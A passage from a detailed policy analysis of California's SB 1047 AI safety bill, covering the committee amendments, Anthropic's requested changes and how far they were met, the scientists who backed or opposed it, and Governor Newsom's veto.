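The largest change was to abolish the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers had to decide whether a model was safe before training it, when they could not know until afterward. In April the Senate's staff had rejected this objection because a developer unable to rule out the dangers could still train the model if it took precautions. In June the Assembly's staff quoted the objection with approval and called the exemption confusing. But they also thought it made little sense to exempt some of the most powerful models, so they required every developer of a covered model to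 write a protocol and assess the risks. The Chamber's objection therefore led to a stricter bill, although a researcher who counted how many of its objections led to changes would record this one as a success.

The 2023 outline gave a reviewing body power to conduct audits, but the spring 2024 bill required them only "as appropriate" and let the state choose whether to accredit auditors. In a letter, the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate committee either to let the Frontier Model Division audit developers or to require independent audits, and the Senate's staff suggested that Wiener consider something similar. The Assembly committee then made outside audits mandatory. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The sequence suggests that the Institute's letter influenced this change, but the Assembly's staff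 do not say where they got the idea.

The staff also closed loopholes that look minor but could have made the bill ineffective. The definition of a developer excluded computing clusters, so they asked whether OpenAI could escape the law by buying one to train its next model. A company could also have copied its own model onto different machines and called the copy an exempt "derivative". The staff thought that requiring developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model might only oblige them to try not to, so they replaced this with a clear prohibition. Another clause excluded harms that would have been almost as easy to cause without the model. The staff pointed out that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them without it. They limited the exclusion to information that was already publicly available, and admitted that this was imperfect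 too.

In a further concession to the open-source community, the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls and clarified that developers could build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model.

The staff were also unsure that the bill's computing thresholds would remain suitable. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text). According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff therefore let the Frontier Model Division revise both computing thresholds from 2027, though not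 the $100 million minimum. Because this gave the Division more power, they put a five-member board over it, with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. Wiener dropped the Division from the bill in August, after Anthropic objected to it.

The analysis labels all of these changes "Committee amendments" and names two staff members, Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, as its authors. The sponsors had some input, since the staff report what "the author and sponsors" had meant by the clause on harms. But the staff mostly give their own reasons, and several of the changes fix mistakes that Wiener and the sponsors had left in the bill. Wiener also promised the committee that he would rework the enforcement rules, expand whistleblower protection and move CalCompute into the state's university system, where his 2023 outline had put it.

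## What did developers get changed in SB 1047?

Anthropic got about half of the changes it requested in SB 1047. The most important change greatly reduced the power the bill gave the state to fine a developer before a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected to the bill, although the amendments would have eased their duties too.

The bargaining came after the June 2024 committee rewrite, when the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a support-if-amended letter, copied to Wiener. The company promised to support the bill if Wiener made every change on its list, and said it "may or may not" support it if he made only some. Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. They appeared in the 19 August version of the bill, and further amendments followed on 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*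 (2024).

### Deterrence instead of early enforcement

The July version of the bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and to consider guidance that the planned Frontier Model Division had not yet written. If the protocol or the tests fell short, the state could sue for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic wanted to replace most of this pre-harm enforcement with liability after a catastrophe.

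Under Anthropic's plan, every company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol, but could decide what to put in it. The state could step in early only if a company had no protocol, failed to follow it, made false statements about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider whether the protocol had fallen short of best practice and whether that had materially contributed to the harm. If so, the developer would share the liability, even if a terrorist had caused the harm.

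The plan builds on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Courts in such cases often ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Anthropic pointed out that no court would blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

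The best argument for the plan is that in 2024 nobody knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months writing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Officials who had never trained a frontier model would probably make more mistakes, and their mistakes would bind every company. Under a liability rule, each company can change its methods as soon as it learns something. A company that doubts the danger can skip the precautions, but it risks being held liable if it is wrong.

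But liability only deters a company that could pay for the damage. If a company worth $5 billion causes a disaster costing $100 billion, its owners lose at most $5 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, which the bill was about. Money also can't make up for mass deaths. And victims of an attack might struggle to prove that a flaw in one company's protocol contributed to it.

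The sponsors argued for earlier enforcement because the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would be of little use if the state could only enforce it afterwards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), quoted a think tank's warning that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. It also quoted current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin defended keeping court orders available before any harm, on the grounds that the legal bar for them was "high but reachable when truly necessary".

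Anthropic accepted part of this reasoning. In its July letter, it said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and its plan let the state act when a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic (2024) wrote in a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August, that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked. So the company and the sponsors disagreed partly about timing.

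### Fifteen requests and their results

Anthropic requested six main changes and nine that it called minor. The table compares them with the amended bill, using the marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The first six rows show the main requests.

| Anthropic's request | The amended bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
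| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for unsafe conduct only after harm or at imminent risk; court orders possible for any violation | Partly met |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in "reasonable care" | Quality of the protocol and three related factors | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | No Division; the agency also writes safety guidance and audit rules | Partly met |
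| Remove the uniform pricing rules | No pricing rules | Met |
| Remove the checks on cloud customers | Same checks | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protection for reports of any breach of the safety duties, or of any AI model that poses an unreasonable risk | Refused |
| Expect less exact and reproducible test plans | General procedure before training; detailed test records before release | Partly met |
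| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer completes its own assessment | Exemption for "reasonable evaluation" | Met |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | No perjury penalty | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harms", and delete the catch-all category | Neither change | Refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the state | Publication, plus a copy and a yearly statement for the attorney general | Partly met |
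| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors may use the developer's reporting process instead of creating their own | Partly met |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | No mention of deletion, but courts may order any appropriate relief | Partly met |
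| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |

Wiener limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, then skips the test, and no harm results. The July bill would have let the state fine the company. Anthropic's plan would also have let the state act, because the company had not followed its own protocol. Under the amended bill, the state could fine the company only if skipping the test had created an imminent risk to public safety. Otherwise, the state could only ask a court to order the company to run the test.

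Calvin and Anthropic interpreted the power to seek court orders differently. Calvin said California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and that the amendments brought the bill closer to this existing law. Anthropic told Newsom that the attorney general could still use them to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". The amended bill no longer mentioned deletion or shutdown as remedies. The June version had reserved deletion for cases of harm or imminent threat, but the amended bill set no such limit on court orders.

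The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, so the state would no longer have an office devoted to frontier models or charge developers fees to pay for it. But the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed the Division, took over its three most important tasks. The agency would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and set rules for auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able only to raise the thresholds, so that the law would cover fewer models over time, but the amended bill let it lower them too. The amendments also removed the Labor Commissioner's power to sue, which the July version had included.

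The "reasonable care" clause is the closest match between the letter and the bill. Courts would have considered the quality of a developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have settled a case. The comparison with competitors would have put pressure on the least careful company, since its rivals' protocols could have been used as evidence against it.

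Anthropic feared that broad whistleblower protection would encourage leaks of company secrets for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophes. The final bill protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. It also counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks as employees. Anthropic got more of what it wanted on contractors and reporting deadlines a year later, when SB 53 allowed 15 days for most incident reports and the legislature removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

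### Stricter rules in the same amendments

The amendments also made the bill stricter, especially on audits. Yearly outside audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028. Under the earlier version, the Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance for auditors. The amended bill required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules, the first by the start of 2027. Since audits would begin before that deadline, auditors in the first year might have had to rely on general best practice. The attorney general would also gain the power to seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misreported their findings, up to $10 million for a group of related violations.

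Developers would also have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. Under the earlier version of the bill, they would have sent the full documents to the Division. The public would have seen much more under the new rule. Anthropic's letter had asked for publication of the protocols, but not the audit reports.

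Wiener also narrowed the bill's exclusion for publicly available information, so that it applied only to information an ordinary person could reasonably have found. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines little-known virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon, which the bill would now clearly cover. The board overseeing the agency's work on frontier models grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety.

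### A score of one half

Wiener met four of Anthropic's requests, partly met seven and refused four. With equal weights, the preference-attainment score is

(4 × 1 + 7 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 15 = 0.5

The six main requests also score 0.5 on their own, as do the nine minor ones. In his letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

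The match is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half the requests won only partial concessions. The score would be 0.73 if these all counted as successes and 0.27 if they all counted as failures. Giving triple weight to the three requests central to the deterrence plan (on early enforcement, reasonable care and the Division) raises the score only slightly, to 0.55.

The score probably understates how satisfied Anthropic was, because the company won most of the change it cared about most. It lost three requests, on the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules, but Amodei named these only under "miscellaneous other issues". He wrote that the amendments had greatly reduced the company's concerns about innovation, and that the burdens of the remaining provisions would probably be manageable if officials were sensible.

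The score also leaves out audits because none of the fifteen requests concerned them, though audits were part of the first concern Amodei listed in August. He worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with vague duties such as "reasonable care" under binding rules from a state agency. The agency might then use those rules to control developers, much as Anthropic had feared the Division would use its guidance. Amodei did not expect this to happen, but he thought the wording was ambiguous enough to allow it.

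He concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain. LAist listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, but in the letter he never asked Newsom to sign it. Anthropic had offered full support if all its requested changes were made. Wiener made many of them and received a favourable assessment instead.

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing?

Others asked for several of these changes before Anthropic did. In April, three months before Anthropic's letter, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and the deletion of models (CalChamber, 2024). The Chamber could therefore claim success on some of the same changes in the table, though it opposed the bill before and after the amendments. Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rules to feedback from startups and larger companies, and does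 not single out Anthropic.

The evidence for Anthropic's influence is stronger where its proposals were specific. It asked for the quality of the protocol to count toward "reasonable care", and the next version of the bill included this. Anthropic also proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was higher. The new version included only the $10 million figure, so the threshold for a model that cost $1 billion was $10 million rather than the $100 million under Anthropic's rule. Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

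Senator Scott Wiener needed votes as well as Anthropic's approval. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the bill passed 49–15 on 28 August. It might have passed without the changes, since the Senate had approved a stricter version almost unanimously in May, but the bill's opponents were much better organised by August. Wiener could use Anthropic's letter to show that at least one frontier developer considered the bill workable.

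### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. OpenAI's objection applied to any state law on frontier AI and gave Wiener no particular provision to amend, so preference attainment can't measure how far he met it.

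Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times a week before the amendments that the company agreed with the bill's goals but worried about innovation, particularly in open-source AI. He called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", which suggests Meta did not expect edits to satisfy the company. Meta declined to discuss the amendments when they came out.

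Meta had more at stake than Anthropic or OpenAI because it lets people download and modify its Llama models. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and people had downloaded it 20 million times by August. Meta cannot monitor those copies, so it would have more trouble meeting a duty to guard against dangerous modifications.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, publicly supported the bill in the last days before the Assembly vote, too late to have influenced the August amendments. His support was unusual for the head of a frontier developer, since the law would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model.

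### Open-source developers and academics

Several changes were for people who build on other companies' models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. Open-source models may already have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before someone downloads them, so under the amendments a person would count as the new developer only if they had done enough fine-tuning to pass the whole threshold alone. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop groups from splitting up their work to avoid the law.

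Another change made the original developer responsible only if its model caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The developer would not be responsible if a criminal modified a safe model to make it dangerous but could have built an equally dangerous one from scratch just as easily.

The amendments also affected academics. The amended bill placed CalCompute within the University of California as far as possible. Wiener had promised this in June, so the change did not result from the developers' letters. The enlarged board also had two seats for academics with AI expertise instead of one.

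Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill. He said the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and had appeased a couple of leading companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers. He gave too little credit to the $10 million threshold, which would have freed nearly all academic fine-tuning from the bill's duties. But the threshold did not help the companies that release the original models. If a university spent $1 million modifying a covered Meta model, the university would have had no duties under the bill, but Meta would still have had to assess the risks of such modifications before releasing the model. Academics who depended on free access to large models could reasonably fear that companies would stop releasing them.

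## What did scientists do for and against SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

Prominent scientists took opposing sides on SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill from the day Wiener introduced it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom opponents in Congress treated as their expert. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His reasons overlap only partly with Li's, and most of the evidence that investors persuaded him is second-hand.

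### The case Bengio and Hinton made

Hinton and Bengio both endorsed the bill in the press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued to announce it in February 2024. Hinton, who had left Google the year before to warn about AI, wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought California was a natural place to start. Bengio called the bill a major step toward what he had been recommending to legislators. Wiener's office reused Hinton's statement word for word when the Assembly passed the bill in August, so the repeated statement is not evidence of what he thought of the amended version.

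Their fullest argument came on 7 August, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. The other two signatories were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. The four called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Under it, companies would need no licence or permission to train or release a model, would assess their own risks, and would not be automatically liable if a catastrophe occurred.

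The four professors wrote that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but that the risks were probable and serious enough to justify safety tests, and that some could emerge within years. They also thought voluntary promises were unreliable because companies had too much to gain from cutting corners, and gave Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let a company police itself.

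Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that, if so, companies should not object to being held accountable for preventing them. This argument works better for liability than for the bill's other duties, because a company that causes no catastrophe pays no damages but still has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers.

Bengio's *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August. He concentrated on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and described one that people were using on a huge scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could recall the model. He concluded that society had to weigh the risks of much more capable models before their release, and do so democratically rather than leave the decision to the most reckless company.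 He also hoped that further amendments would meet some of industry's concerns. Wiener announced his amendments the same day.

### The scientists who opposed it

In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on 6 August, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it. She expected developers to become defensive because they can't predict every use. She also objected to the shutdown duty, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could turn off, and that academics and students, who can't afford to train large models themselves, would lose the open ones they study.

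Li thought the bill also failed to address the harms AI was already causing, such as bias and deepfakes. She called its thresholds arbitrary. She wrote that academic models fell below them in 2024 but might exceed them if governments invested more in university research. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to help Wiener write a better law.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, objected to the bill's whole approach. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he said it regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". On this view, the law should regulate companies that use AI to screen patients or drive cars, because the danger depends on the use. In July, Fortune (2024) also named LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, among the bill's critics.

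Ng's approach works for businesses that use AI openly and can be sued, but much less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen will not comply with rules on applications, and the developer may be the only law-abiding company in a position to prevent the attack. Supporters therefore wanted duties on the developer. Ng could answer that nobody had shown that models gave terrorists much help, and experts disagreed in 2024 about whether they did.

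Other academics objected that the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard was impossible to meet. A group of Caltech researchers wrote that developers could not guarantee the safety of every use of a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the standard did not require such a guarantee. It says the misunderstanding likely contributed to Wiener's decision in August to replace the standard with "reasonable care", which is probably less strict.

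Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, raised a narrower concern in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, saying that Wiener's changes had reduced the harm to open-source developers but that compliance would still be a significant burden. The bill also divided the founders of the AI company Answer.AI. Eric Ries endorsed it at its introduction, while Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists Jeremy Howard among the bill's opponents.

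### What they had at stake

Several opponents had business interests in AI. Fortune described Li only as a computer scientist, but a writer quoted by Astral Codex Ten noted that she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. Ng was managing general partner of AI Fund, which invests in start-ups. LeCun worked for Meta, which objected to the bill.

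On the other side, Fortune disclosed below Bengio's article defending the bill that the office of Wiener, the bill's author, had "facilitated" the article. The four professors gave their university posts in their letter and mentioned no financial interests. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents of the bill called the stake a conflict of interest.

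These connections are a reason to check each person's claims, but they do not make the claims false. Two can be checked against the bill.

### Could developers still release open models?

Li wrote that SB 1047 would require a kill switch for every model above the threshold. A developer can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded, so such a requirement would have made it illegal to release the largest models openly.

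The Assembly's privacy committee had tried to prevent this in June, but its wording was unclear. As Brookings explains, the duty covered derivatives of a model "controlled by a developer", and the bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives. That suggested downloaded copies were exempt, but the duty also covered "a covered model", with no mention of control. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued from this second phrase that developers had to be able to shut down all covered models, including those they no longer controlled.

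Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, insisted on 11 August that the bill was "clear" and exempted models once they had left the developer's possession. He intended this exemption, but the text was not clear. His August amendments then applied the words "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well. Li's reading was therefore defensible on 6 August but wrong by the time the legislature voted. Her article and the Andreessen Horowitz letter may have helped prompt the correction, though neither she nor the firm is known to have softened their opposition as a result.

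The bill's duty to take reasonable care could still have discouraged some open releases. Brookings cites evidence that people could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards, a jury might have decided that releasing its weights was careless. Bengio accepted this consequence, writing that complying with the bill would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Li was right that the bill might restrict open models, but she blamed the wrong provision.

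### Did it cover start-ups?

The bill had no exemption for small or new companies. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a start-up that trained a model above both the computing and cost thresholds would have had the same duties as Google.

Wiener therefore slightly overstated the exemption when he wrote that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". Bengio and colleagues were more careful, writing that training costs above $100 million were out of reach "for all but the largest startups".

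By contrast, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train a single model, and start-ups also spend their money on salaries, failed experiments and running their products.

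Ramaswamy also wrote that at least three existing models had passed one of the bill's thresholds: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. He used the lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The companies had trained these three models from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26 operations, and by his own figures the bill did not cover them.

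Third, he claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings calls this a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer. The August amendments ruled it out anyway by setting a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

Start-ups had a better argument that did not depend on the bill covering them. Many build products on models that larger companies give away, and Ng argued that the threat of a lawsuit from the attorney general would make those companies stop sharing them. How often this would have happened depends on how many open models were dangerous enough to make their developers worry about legal action, which nobody could know in advance.

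### From Li's article to Congress

The start-up incubator Y Combinator had already attacked the kill switch in June, calling it a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media. But Li's article gave this objection the backing of a respected academic, and other opponents quickly used it.

On 7 August, a day after Li's article appeared, Representative Zoe Lofgren sent Wiener a letter that looks like a response to it but probably was not. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represented part of Silicon Valley. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she warned that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models. She cited a Stanford paper and a federal report on open models, but not Li, and one day is little time to write a three-page letter with footnotes. Lofgren and Li may have heard the same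 argument from the same people.

The use of Li's article is easier to trace from 9 August, when CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, published a summary of it alongside its own objections. On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. They wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected misinformation and deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The writer quoted by Astral Codex Ten reports that the letter prominently cited Li.

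Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined them within days. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and in the same statement described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". The statement is direct evidence that Pelosi used Li's reputation to make her case, but not that Li changed Pelosi's mind. In late August, Fortune (2024) pointed to another possible motive. Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter Christine for it.

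After Wiener's amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August. Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat, had signed the letter to Newsom. Both praised the "great improvements", supported CalCompute and the whistleblower rules, and no longer mentioned the kill switch, but they still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. They argued that the government could better prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the physical materials, and that a developer in another state could release an open model that Californians would then download. In the second argument, they overlooked that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, though the argument would have been true of a foreign developer with no business in the state.

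In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice-president of political affairs, replied to Pelosi and the eight other members of Congress before the Assembly's floor vote. He did not mention Li. He accused the members of repeating industry talking points and said they could pass a federal law if they disliked state ones. He also answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, and that responsibility for a heavily fine-tuned model passed to whoever had fine-tuned it.

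Gandhi also said it was false that the bill relied on nonexistent federal testing guidance, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July. Wiener had been more cautious a few days earlier, acknowledging that the institute's guidance on the most powerful models was still a draft. Gandhi asked the members to withdraw their opposition, but Lofgren congratulated Newsom after the veto, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024).

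Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He told her that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the kill switch did not apply to open models outside the developer's control. He also complained that her article did not tell readers that companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

### The companies' employees and the actors' union

Supporters also recruited people who worked for the developers. More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies backed the bill in an open letter, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Three former OpenAI researchers, Cullen O'Keefe, Jeffrey Wu and William Saunders, offered to speak to reporters about the bill.

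The people who signed the letter knew the technology, and those whose employers opposed the bill had something to lose by supporting it, so their support is more persuasive than a company's statement in its own interest. But the signers were volunteers from companies that employed many thousands of people, so the letter shows that some insiders were worried, not what most of them thought. According to the release, more than 70 academic researchers also supported the bill. No matching count of academic opponents exists, so the number can't show which side most researchers were on.

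The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which backed SB 1047, had political influence because Hollywood matters in California. According to Astral Codex Ten, the union's letter to Newsom was mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, and SB 1047 dealt with neither. A group of artists later wrote an open letter that focused more on catastrophes. The bill's sponsors listed more than 180 artists and several large unions outside the film industry as supporters, and reported that over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign.

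### The votes

According to the official roll calls, the Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's office instead announced 49–15 in the Assembly, Astral Codex Ten gives 29–9 for the Senate, and KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reports an Assembly vote of 41–16, with 41–9 in a photo caption. Some of these are probably early counts, since Assembly members can add their votes after the result.

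Only one senator voted against the bill in May, but nine did in August, even though Wiener had weakened it in between. The bill got 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for his veto. First, the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, and it took no account of whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. Third, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

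Newsom rejected two arguments that other opponents had made. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He did not mention open models, the kill switch or start-ups, which took up most of Li's article.

Newsom's first reason drew the most criticism. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held Newsom's view, since most opponents had wanted assurances that the law would leave smaller models alone. But the worry about small models had some basis. President Biden's executive order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, because even a small model of this kind might help design a pathogen. This is a reason to add a second threshold for specialised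 models, but it doesn't obviously justify leaving the largest models unregulated.

The second reason is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications and has the same weakness, because a general-purpose model that summarises emails for one customer may help another plan a cyberattack. The bill required a developer to assess the model once for catastrophic risks and did not set separate standards for each harmless use.

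On the third point, Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill and that calling it unscientific was "patently absurd". Newsom did not specify what evidence would have satisfied him, but he announced the same day that a group of experts, including Li, would advise the state on AI.

Wiener said he would have welcomed these comments while he could still change the bill. He had told KQED in August that he made his amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor. Newsom objected to the bill's basic design, so none of the changes Anthropic had obtained could have resolved his objections.

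### Did investors persuade him?

Investors ran the most visible campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz openly stated its interest in the outcome. Ramaswamy wrote that the firm had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. He argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, duplicated existing laws against bioweapons and cyberattacks, and would drive companies out of California.

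Some of the campaign was misleading. Y Combinator promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Brookings explains that the bill's perjury penalty, which Wiener removed in August, would have applied only to statements a developer knew to be false. Ramaswamy had a better version of the objection, which was that executives would have had to make uncertain judgments about risk under oath, and their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, making their statements less useful.

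The evidence about private lobbying is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's account relies on anonymous supporters of SB 1047 and names three investors who opposed the bill: Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. It describes Conway as one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors. Conway organised technology executives against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office. The blog says only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and does not report what he told Newsom.

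Conway's donation in 2021 would have given him access to the governor, but it is not evidence of what happened in 2024. The message in which Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for siding with "freedom to compute" shows only that Andreessen was pleased. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the veto, but she was one of the bill's sponsors and gave no details of how it had happened.

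Newsom may not have needed much persuading. Near the start of his veto message, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He could have vetoed the bill because he worried about losing them, even if no investor had called him, and the public record would look much the same.

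## What did academic panels contribute to SB 53?

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked an academic panel for advice on regulating frontier models, and much of SB 53 follows that advice. The panel supplied evidence, a list of principles and some of the bill's wording, but did not draft the bill. Wiener and the sponsors turned the advice into legal duties in July 2025, and an Assembly committee then added outside audits.

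### How the panel worked

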